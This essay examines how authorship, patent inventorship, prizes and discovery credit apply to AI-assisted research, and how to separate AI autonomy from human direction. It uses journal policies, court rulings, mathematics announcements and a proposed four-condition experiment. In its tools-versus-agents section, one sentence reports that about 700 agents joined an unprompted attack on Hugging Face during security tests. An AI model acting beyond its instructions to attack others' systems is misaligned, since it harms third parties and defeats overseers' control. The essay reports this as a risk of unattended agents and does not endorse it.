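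The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* also reserves the right to request an author's prompts and outputs as evidence, so a log is worth keeping even for a journal that doesn't require one.

ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* notes that AI tools may use sources without attribution, and makes people responsible for citing those sources and ruling out plagiarism. Authors cannot fully comply with this rule. They can check for copied sentences and search for earlier papers, but if the model learned an idea from somebody's unpublished draft, no author outside the AI company could find out. Authors can therefore honestly report only what they searched and what they found.

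### CRediT and a section for the AI

Many journals also ask for a statement of who did what, using CRediT's fourteen roles:

- conceptualisation, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis and investigation
- resources, data curation, visualisation, and two roles for writing and editing
- supervision, project administration and funding acquisition

Under CRediT, the chemist would claim conceptualisation and supervision, and the student would claim investigation and perhaps methodology. CRediT has no place for the model because it describes people's contributions. If an AI did the formal analysis, the person who ran the AI will probably claim that role, and readers will assume that person did the analysis.

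A common proposal is to require every paper to include a section on AI contributions. *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Crawford, Purvis and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in a journal on university teaching, sets out a statement that the journal can enforce. For each CRediT role, such a section could state what the AI did and name the person who checked it. The chemist's entry for conceptualisation might read: "The chemist required that the material survive moist air. The model then proposed forty formulas, and the chemist chose this one."

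Journals couldn't verify most of these entries without the logs. But if they required the section from everyone, including authors who used no AI, nobody could leave out their use of AI without making a false statement. The requirement would also make papers easier to compare.

Research in which people had almost no part is harder to handle. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes AI agents that conducted entire studies with human participants, notes that the major publishers require either human authors or a substantial intellectual contribution from people. Fully autonomous research therefore can't go through ordinary peer review. The paper calls on publishers to distinguish meaningful human accountability from a signature that means little.

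Current authorship rules give people a reason to exaggerate their role. Someone who typed one sentence and received a finished study from an AI has to claim a substantial contribution to get it published, so author lists may be most misleading for research done with the least human involvement.

People can also use these systems within the rules. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an agent system that automated parts of a project on a new way to train neural networks. Human researchers checked the results thoroughly and edited the manuscript, and ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted it after peer review. The researchers kept responsibility for the methods, claims and disclosure, and they stress that the paper was not the system's unaltered output.

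### A conference where the AI came first

In October 2025, Agents4Science, a one-day online conference, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as first author. *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) describes the event as a controlled, low-risk environment for developing norms about AI's role in research. AI agents had to do most of the research and writing. According to Agents4Science, papers that depended heavily on laboratory work by people were out of scope.

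Smithsonian Magazine reports that the conference received 315 submissions. AI reviewers cut these to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48.

The organisers also asked the human authors how much the AI had contributed. They reported that AI did more than half of the hypothesis generation in 57% of the submissions and 52% of the accepted papers. People therefore did at least half of this work in more than 40% of the papers, even though the conference was for AI-led research. Only 48 papers were accepted, so the difference between the two groups is too small to show whether human ideas helped a paper get in. AI also played a large part in writing about 90% of the papers.

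These figures depend on what people were willing to report. Authors have a reason to understate the AI's part in an ordinary journal, but they had a reason to overstate it at this conference. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, called the evaluation of AI agents an open research area and warned that the agents can produce false positives.

The author order at Agents4Science revealed little because the rules had fixed it in advance. The disclosures were much more useful. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* publishes the reviews, scores and autonomy ratings for both accepted and rejected papers, so anyone can compare the two groups. Few journals publish anything similar.

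### Inventors

In US patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the inventor must have a specific solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan. The solution must be clear enough for someone of ordinary skill to make it work without extensive research or experimentation. The inventor must also be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise she can't prove later that she had it in mind.

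In the best-known test of whether an AI can be an inventor, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and an emergency light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, held that only a natural person can be an inventor.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in December 2023. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. The judges did not have to decide whether DABUS had devised the inventions, because Thaler himself said it had. They noted that the outcome might well have been different if he had said that he was the inventor and DABUS was a sophisticated tool.

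The rulings settle whether a patent can name an AI, but not how much a person has to do to be named when an AI helped. In February 2024 the US Patent Office answered this question with a test that courts use for human co-inventors, called the *Pannu* factors. Under this test, each person must:

1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention
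3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventor

On 28 November 2025 the Office withdrew that guidance entirely. It now says the *Pannu* factors apply only when deciding whether two or more people are joint inventors. When one person works with an AI, the Office asks whether that person conceived the invention. It treats the AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a database, even if the AI generated ideas. Examiners should reject any application that names an AI as an inventor, and the Office won't accept a claim to an earlier filing date based on a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI.

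The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law hasn't changed. Both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and Rich and Borella attribute the difference to a new administration that wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Courts may still take a stricter view. In March 2026, Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) still treated the November 2025 guidance as current in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*.

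### Someone who only recognises a good answer

Suppose the chemist had typed only "suggest new solid electrolytes". The model returns forty formulas, and she sees at once that one is valuable. If she applies for a patent on that compound, did she invent it?

Before the researcher saw the AI's list of compounds, she had only a general goal, so she hadn't conceived anything. Afterwards she could describe the compound exactly. If any competent chemist could make it from the formula, she meets the test for conception, except that it's unclear whether the idea formed in her mind, since it came to her complete.

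In her favour, inventors have always been allowed to use other people's help. The guidance cites an 1853 decision about Samuel Morse, the inventor of the telegraph, in which the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from conversations with experts. If the AI is a tool, its list might count as the same kind of information.

But Morse used what he learned to work out his own invention. If a colleague had sent the chemist the formula in a letter, the colleague would be the inventor, even if the chemist recognized that the formula was good. It would be odd if she became the inventor just because a machine sent it instead.

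The 2024 guidance addressed this case, saying that recognising the value of an AI's output did not necessarily make someone an inventor, particularly if the value would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill. The 2025 guidance doesn't repeat this, but it does say that anyone who patents a plant must have helped create it as well as appreciating its uniqueness and reproducing it, even when an AI assisted. Plant patents have their own statute, so this doesn't settle the chemist's case, but it suggests that courts could decide that recognising an output's value isn't enough.

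The argument against her looks stronger. If it is right, the compound has no inventor and nobody can hold a valid patent on it. She might still get a patent, because the Patent Office presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. But if she sued a competitor for copying the compound, the competitor could demand her log, find the forty formulas and argue that she had conceived none of them.

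In the original story she did more, but it may not have been enough to make her an inventor. Requiring the material to survive moist air was still setting a goal, and choosing three formulas was still selection. The student may have a better claim, because US courts also require the inventor of a new chemical to know how to make it. If finding the furnace schedule took more than ordinary skill, nobody had fully conceived the compound until he found it, which could make him a joint inventor. The safest patent would cover the schedule itself, because a person clearly worked that out.

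### Prizes

When AI contributes to a discovery, scientific prizes have mostly honoured the people who developed it. The Nobel Foundation's rules let at most three people share a science prize, and the 2024 chemistry prize went to two of AlphaFold's developers and to David Baker, for designing proteins. Awarding a prize for a tool avoids having to decide who discovered each protein structure it predicts.

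It won't always be possible to avoid the question of whether an AI can make a discovery. Duede and Friedman point out that the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics honoured François Englert and Peter Higgs for the "theoretical discovery" of a mechanism that experiments later confirmed. If a correct prediction can be a discovery, an AI's output shouldn't be ruled out just because it is a prediction. They cite a 2025 *Nature* article in which Dashun Wang argues that prizes must recognise machine contributions, but they think an AI can make a discovery without being a reasonable candidate for a prize.

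Giving prizes to people is sensible, since a prize also rewards effort and encourages a career. A committee could still describe the AI's contribution in the citation.

Prizes are also bad at recognising earlier work, with or without AI. In 2010, Grigori Perelman turned down the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture, partly because he considered Richard Hamilton's contribution as great as his own. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa would be in a similar position to Hamilton if the institute ever gave a prize for the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026.

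### Does a discoverer have to understand?

The rules for papers and patents can exclude AI by definition. Nobody has the authority to set such a rule for "discoverer", so philosophers have tried to work out what the word means.

Duede and Friedman begin with two cases. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. In 2004, Neil Shubin and his colleagues found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil from the transition between fish and land animals, after years of searching Arctic rocks for such a fossil. Most people would say Shubin's team made a scientific discovery and the farmers only came across something.

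The view Duede and Friedman call cognitivist explains the difference by what was going on in the finders' minds. Its supporters propose up to three requirements. The discoverer must be competent in the field, be aware of the strengths and limits of that competence, and have general knowledge of the field, not just of one narrow task. Shubin's team met all three requirements and the farmers met none. AI systems also seem to fall short of them. Nobody can be sure whether a model reached its answer through relevant reasoning or through some accidental feature of its data, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

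Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed what she called "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. She couldn't explain it or say whether it mattered. Other astronomers, including her supervisor Antony Hewish, helped establish that it came from a pulsar, a new kind of star. Hewish received a Nobel Prize and she didn't, which many people consider an injustice because she had discovered the pulsar.

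Bell Burnell's case shows that someone can be a discoverer without understanding the find at the time. It is a weaker argument against requiring competence, because she knew the charts well enough to see that the signal was unusual and knew to keep collecting data. A cognitivist could require that kind of competence instead of understanding and still exclude the farmers.

But some AI systems might meet the lower requirement. The Claude agent that found the ART array also noticed something odd and investigated it. Its behaviour looks much like Bell Burnell's, so the cognitivist would have to explain why that behaviour counts as competence in her case and not in the agent's. It isn't enough to point out that the agent's reasoning is hidden, since people often can't say how they got their ideas either.

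### Closing a gap in knowledge

Duede and Friedman themselves think that a discoverer succeeds in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed one, because no existing theory accounted for her signal. Shubin's team bridged one that biologists already knew about. The farmers did neither, because they exposed the statues by accident and archaeologists did the remaining work.

Their main AI example is a 2023 result from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, on packing items into as few bins as possible when each item must be placed before the next one appears. Suppose each bin holds 100, the next item has size 48, and the first open bin has 70 left and the second has 50. A standard rule called first-fit uses the first bin with enough room, which is the one with 70 left. Another rule, best-fit, uses the fullest bin with enough room, which is the one with 50 left, and leaves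 a gap of 2 that will probably stay empty.

FunSearch uses the same kind of evolutionary search as AlphaEvolve. After about a million rounds, it had produced a new rule that packs items tightly but tends to avoid leaving small, useless gaps. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering this rule because the human researchers "could not have gotten there alone".

That reason would apply to ordinary instruments too. Bell Burnell couldn't have found the pulsar without the telescope, but nobody says that the telescope discovered it. Duede and Friedman do exclude calculators and standard laboratory techniques, because they say these only speed up the search for answers that people could already obtain in principle. But people could also have written and tested packing rules for as long as it took, so the difference between the two cases looks like a matter of degree.

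Another of their arguments depends on a loose use of words. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts a protein's structure, which then leads to a cure for hair loss without human intervention. They say it would be natural to speak of "the discovery of" that structure. It would, but someone who thinks AlphaFold's developers discovered the structure could use the same phrase, since it doesn't specify who made the discovery.

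Scientists have raised a different objection with Duede and Friedman, that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other scientists and have them take it seriously. Duede and Friedman accept that present AI systems usually lack this standing, but see this as a social barrier that will probably disappear. They also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues rejected his evidence that handwashing prevented deadly infections in new mothers. Their objection to the requirement is a good one, because someone with no standing at all could have made the same discovery.

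Society would lose something if it gave up the cognitivist requirements, because expecting discoverers to explain why a finding matters helps other scientists decide where to spend time and money. If AI systems become discoverers but can't reliably give these explanations, someone else will have to.

### Discovery by a group

The philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi, whose work Duede and Friedman cite, question whether a discovery must have a single discoverer. In their view, a collective makes the discovery, and its members can include machines. They credit each member according to the character of its contribution, which they judge by six features. The table applies these features to the chemist's compound.

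| Feature | Chemist | AI model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Her requirement made the formula much more likely to appear | It produced the formula | He turned the formula into a material |
| How hard it would be to replace | Another expert might have set the same requirement | Other models might have listed the same formula | Another skilled chemist might have found the schedule |
| Time and effort | Planning, sorting and supervision | One model run | Two failures and a success |
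| Directness | High | High | High |
| Originality | Moderate, if other experts overlooked moisture | Depends on how close the formula is to earlier ones | Depends on how unusual the schedule is |
| Leadership and independence | High | Low | Some, since he changed the schedule |

No single feature is necessary or sufficient, and Clark and Khosrowi don't say how much each feature should count. They expect people to keep disagreeing about who belongs in the collective and how much credit each member deserves. They think AlphaFold is a serious candidate for membership because its contributions are relevant, direct and hard to replace, although it does poorly on leadership.

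They also answer the objection that crediting a machine is pointless because it can't enjoy credit. If the people get all the credit, they get more than they earned, as an author does when nobody mentions the ghostwriter. Saying what the machine did keeps the human share accurate, whether or not the machine benefits.

One weakness of Clark and Khosrowi's account is that a laboratory director who could have shut the project down counts as highly relevant to its success, even if the director contributed no ideas. They acknowledge that powerful people might claim more credit than they deserve, and say their approach would need safeguards. It is still the most useful of these views for a discovery like the chemist's, because the cognitivist and gap views are both about whom to call the discoverer, and the facts of her case don't clearly single anyone out.

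### How people give credit in practice

For a paper at CHI 2025, a conference on human–computer interaction, Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers how much credit a partner should get for helping to write something. The answers depended on the type and amount of help and on who took the initiative. But respondents consistently gave an AI less credit than a person for equivalent contributions. They also thought it important to disclose the use of AI.

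Asking people to divide the credit therefore won't give a neutral measure of who contributed what. But the result concerns writing, and scientists judging a proof or a compound might answer differently.

When an AI gets no credit for a result, the credit doesn't automatically go to the person who used it. In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued that people who use generative AI face an asymmetry between credit and blame. In their view, a user who gets a good result with little skill or effort earns little praise for it, but is still to blame for publishing a harmful or false one, because the user should have checked it.

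Earp and colleagues later tested public opinion in an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. People gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the AI had been customised with the user's own earlier writing. Customising the AI generally made no significant difference to how much people blamed users for a harmful text.

Journal policies have the same asymmetry. They hold the chemist fully accountable for the model's formula and forbid her to present it as her own idea. Both rules are reasonable, but together they discourage honesty. If she discloses that the model produced the formula, she may lose some of the praise but is still fully responsible, whereas concealing it lets her keep the praise unless somebody sees the log.

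### One compound and several lists

The table shows how far the lists can diverge for the chemist's compound if the Warsaw group made it first.

| | Author of the chemist's paper | Inventor on a US patent | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Doubtful | The best candidate if discovery requires understanding, and otherwise part of the group |
| Student | Yes | Possibly, if the furnace schedule took more than ordinary skill | Part of the group |
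| AI model | No | No | Yes if bridging a gap is enough, or as part of the group |
| Warsaw group | No | No | First to reach the compound, though not to publish it |

Similarly, people wrote the paper about the packing rule, but Duede and Friedman say that the AI made the discovery. To patent a packing machine that used the rule, a delivery company would have to name a person who had conceived the machine. If an AI had designed the machine too, there might be no such person.

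The names on a paper or patent don't prove who made a discovery. A company can't show that its AI didn't discover something by pointing out that no paper or patent names the AI, because the rules would exclude it even if it had done everything. Nor does a patent prove that an idea came from the scientist it names, since the Patent Office usually takes the applicant's word for who the inventors are.

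Settling any of these lists by bargaining is also a mistake. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI tried to do this when it proposed that he alone write the Navier–Stokes paper.

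## Judging whether autonomy or human direction drove the result

Even if the AI deserves most of the credit for the chemist's formula, it may not have worked autonomously. Credit depends on what the AI contributed, while autonomy depends on who made the choices during the work.

A system with almost no autonomy can supply the decisive step. If a model answers a chemist's single prompt with a formula no chemist would have thought of, it deserves a lot of credit. The case shows that a question-answering tool can help an expert, but it isn't evidence that an AI could run the project.

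An agent can also make every choice and add very little. Suppose the chemist gives an agent control of a robotic furnace for a week. Without direction, it plans and runs two hundred syntheses, then recommends the temperature her student would have tried first, so the lab didn't need the agent to find it.

### Tools and agents

The distinction matters because of an older argument about what kind of AI people need. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky thought that even an extremely powerful AI could be a tool that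 calculates the best action and explains it to a person, who decides what to do.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people who let their systems act will outcompete those who don't, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. His other argument, which bears directly on discovery, is that a system gets better at finding answers when it can choose which calculation to do next, which data to collect and which experiment to run. If so, a tool that waits for questions will fall behind on hard problems.

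Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a different version of the tool view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. He argues that together they could match a general-purpose agent, and even develop new services, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal of its own. In a laboratory, one service might propose experiments and another criticise them, while people choose which to run.

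If Karnofsky and Drexler are right, a research funder can give experts good tools and leave the choices to people. But if Branwen is right, keeping people in charge of every step means giving up some discoveries, so laboratories will want to let agents run unattended for weeks, which has its own risks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during security tests in July 2026, although nobody had told them to.

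Both sides of the debate can cite the same discovery as evidence. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least about 42% of these zeros. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had raised the figure to more than 66%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a staff member with no mathematical training had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model generated over 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents (agents started by another agent). Mathematicians then condensed the argument and looked for gaps.

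Karnofsky's supporters could say that a person asked a question, the system wrote an answer, and people decided whether to believe it. Drexler's could add that each subagent had a bounded task. Branwen's could say that no person chose which of the 600 ideas to pursue, and that the person at the keyboard couldn't have done so. All of these descriptions are accurate, but the two sides disagree about whether an expert who chose the questions and had a model answer them one at a time would have reached the same proof. Nobody tried that approach, so the discovery doesn't show which side is right.

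Because the staff member lacked training in the mathematics, they couldn't have typed in a decisive mathematical hint without copying it from somebody else. Asking an untrained person to run the session is therefore a simple way to limit human direction, although it doesn't rule out hints in the scaffold.

### Selection as hidden direction

People also direct a project by choosing which problems to give the AI and which outputs to announce. These choices don't appear in the log of the successful run.

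Choosing an output sometimes takes insight. A mathematician who reads forty attempted proofs and spots the one that works has done part of the discovery. If Lean checks the proofs, the choice takes no insight, but announcing only the successes still affects how autonomous the AI seems. A system that succeeds nine times in ten can work alone on most problems, while one that succeeds once in fifty needs someone to keep supplying problems and discard the failures.

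In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had been open for at least a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that this figure leaves out unsuccessful attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many.

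An experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI shows how much such an estimate can leave out. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still open on his website. Epoch then gave five models one attempt at each problem, with no network access or human guidance and a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A problem counted as solved only if the model produced a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

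Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and reported those too.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 140 times the $1,586 total for the cheapest successes. A company with these results could still truthfully announce that its AI had settled five important problems for under $1,600.

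Because Epoch fixed its rules in advance, it also had to leave out of its score a result that a company choosing its results afterwards would probably have put first. During the official run, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". Epoch had set the budget before OpenAI published Astra's prices, and at the real prices the disproof cost $405, which was over budget.

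The 3% score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, whose disproof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

People still directed this experiment in some ways. Bloom chose the problems by his own taste, and seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Epoch built the scaffold, and people reviewed the Lean statements. But this human input was the same for all five models, so it can't explain why only Astra solved anything.

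### What the attempt count for the 722 manuscripts shows

OpenAI's October 2026 release is more informative than its August one because it includes the number of problems the model attempted, which was roughly 4,000. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, equal to about 9% of the number of problems attempted.

The model's success rate could be higher or lower than that 9%. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. But many of the published results are incomplete. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classify 63% of the 372 results as claims of a full solution and another 27% as claims of special cases. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired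 fourteen.

OpenAI has also not said which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Readers can't tell whether the other 3,600 or so were much harder, or whether the model does well in some fields and badly in others. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The choice of problems may explain much of the difference between the two rates.

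The evidence about human direction is better. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results followed one fixed procedure, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If this is right, staff treated thousands of problems alike, so they had little opportunity to give advice on particular ones. They could still have hinted at an answer in the wording of a question, for instance by asking for a counterexample.

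Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Publishing the prompts would allow a quicker, partial check. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the results, although International Business Times had reported that OpenAI published none.

The most celebrated result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, is one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, said that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal". OpenAI says that people edited the paper for readability, which doesn't reduce the AI's contribution to the mathematics. Leech and colleagues suspect that the result took far more computing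 than the others. The claim that one agent worked from one prompt fits the ordinary papers better than this one, so the ordinary papers aren't good evidence that the zeta proof was autonomous.

Bloom's list offers a partial check on OpenAI's choice of problems, because OpenAI didn't choose the list. According to Epoch's page for *FrontierMath Erdős*, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release, so OpenAI had solved at most a quarter of the list. That fraction isn't a clean measure of what its model could do alone, because Epoch published the list on 1 September and OpenAI could have given those problems extra attention.

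### Measuring who makes the choices

Another approach is to count decisions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

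On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A company could cite the execution figure to claim that its AI does most of the work, a critic could cite the planning figure to claim that people are still in charge, and both would be right about a typical session.

These percentages give every decision the same weight, although the chemist's requirement that the material survive moist air may matter more than nine of Claude's decisions about code. Transcripts also leave out what people decided before they opened the program, so the human share of planning may be higher than 70%. The study covered only interactive sessions, in which a person was there to make decisions. Agents that work unattended may well do more of the planning.

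The study found that each prompt set off about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words when the user seemed to be an expert. Someone who measures autonomy by how much an AI does between instructions will therefore find the most autonomy where the human direction is most expert. Experts may give instructions precise enough to keep an agent working for longer, in which case the extra activity comes partly from the instructions.

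Expert sessions were also more successful. Novices achieved their goal, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value but didn't assign users at random, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks experts choose to give Claude.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges. A jump that large probably reflects a real change in how the company works, but the exact share depends on what the models count as leading. Outside researchers could rate a random sample of the same projects to check the ratings. Even an accurate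 index would not measure the quality of the work Claude led.

In a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results because of their quality. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

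These agents had plenty of autonomy but produced nothing the experts would accept. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. But the result fits the pattern in Claude Code, where people do most of the planning themselves and leave most of the execution to the AI. It is also a good reason not to credit an AI with much of a discovery just because it did much of the work.

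### Comparisons that change two things at once

None of these measurements shows what would have happened with more or less human direction. Tests on the First Proof problems, which had no published solutions, come closer, but their results are hard to interpret.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers tried publicly available models on all ten problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that only two of the proofs held up under expert review. OpenAI thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. The rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but human experts had worked alongside OpenAI's model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

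The experts may explain the difference between two and six. But OpenAI was also using a newer, internal model, which might have done just as well without them. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI later said a simple prompting strategy would be enough for problems like these. If so, a better model can replace some human direction, but that doesn't show how much direction the February model needed.

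In the second round, the organisers removed the human help by running four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions without knowing which system had produced each one. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. This is good evidence of what AI could do alone on problems of that kind, but it doesn't show what an expert would have added.

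### A test that would separate autonomy from direction

A better experiment would vary direction and autonomy separately while keeping the model the same. It needs four conditions.

| | Nobody directs the work | An expert directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers single questions | Software sends the bare problem again and again until the budget runs out | The expert writes each question and decides what to ask next |
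| The model runs as an agent | The agent receives the bare problem and works alone | The expert reads the agent's reports and can redirect it |

The details matter, because selection can easily get back in.

1. Choose 60 problems before starting and publish a hash of the list. They should come from people who have solved them but not published the solutions, as in First Proof, so that every problem has an answer. Very hard open problems would be a bad choice, because every condition might score only about 3%, as Astra did on Bloom's list.
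2. Attempt every problem once in each condition, which makes 240 attempts. Use a fresh session each time, and a different expert for each of the two directed attempts at a problem. Assign the experts at random.
3. Give all the attempts the same model, the same limit on tokens and no network access.
4. Allow one final answer per attempt. When nobody directs the work, the model has to choose which answer to submit. If a person chose the best of twenty answers, that would be human direction.
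5. Report every attempt, including those that crash.
6. Put the answers into the same format, and give each to two referees who don't know which condition it came from.

At $300 each, the 240 attempts would cost $72,000, about a third of what Epoch spent on Bloom's problems. The experts' time could easily cost more. If each directed attempt took a day, the experiment would need 120 days of their work.

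Reporting every attempt helps only if someone can grade the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of agents a topic, tools and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. They avoided selective reporting by releasing the unedited output, but they estimate that reviewing it all would take them months. The problems in the experiment should therefore have short proofs or answers that a computer can check.

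The table shows how to read the results, using invented success rates.

| Single questions, no expert | Single questions, expert | Agent, no expert | Agent, expert | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 12% | 52% | Human direction makes nearly all the difference, as Karnofsky and Drexler would hope |
| 10% | 12% | 50% | 52% | Autonomy makes nearly all the difference, as Branwen would expect |
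| 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | Each helps by the same amount, whether or not the other is present |
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 60% | The two work well only together |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 52% | Either one is enough |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Neither matters, because the model can already answer half the questions |

In the fourth row, an expert adds 5 points when the model answers single questions and 45 points when it runs as an agent. Because the expert's effect depends on how autonomously the model runs, those successes can't be credited to autonomy or direction separately, any more than a field's area can be credited to its length or width separately.

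An expert could also make the results worse, for instance by telling the AI to prove the unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false. If directed agents did worse than undirected ones, that would be a good reason to leave the agents alone on that type of problem.

Sixty problems would be enough to detect large effects. If about 30% of attempts succeed, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the effect of having an expert, and about 23 points for how much more the expert helps an agent than a question-answering model. The experiment could therefore detect the 40-point difference in the fourth row but would probably miss a 10-point difference. Adding a group of experts who work without AI would show whether the directed successes needed the AI.

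The results would apply only to that model, those experts and that type of problem, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improve. The results also wouldn't settle what happened in any particular discovery. If agents solved half of the problems alone and experts added almost nothing, a new result in the same field probably wouldn't have needed an expert's hint, but it could be an exception. The prompts would still be better evidence about that case.

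The experiment also can't measure the value of choosing the problem, because it gives everyone the same list. The *FrontierMath Erdős* paper points out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research. Measuring the value of that choice would take a second experiment, in which experts and agents each propose problems in the same field, and other specialists, who don't know who proposed each problem, judge which are worth solving.
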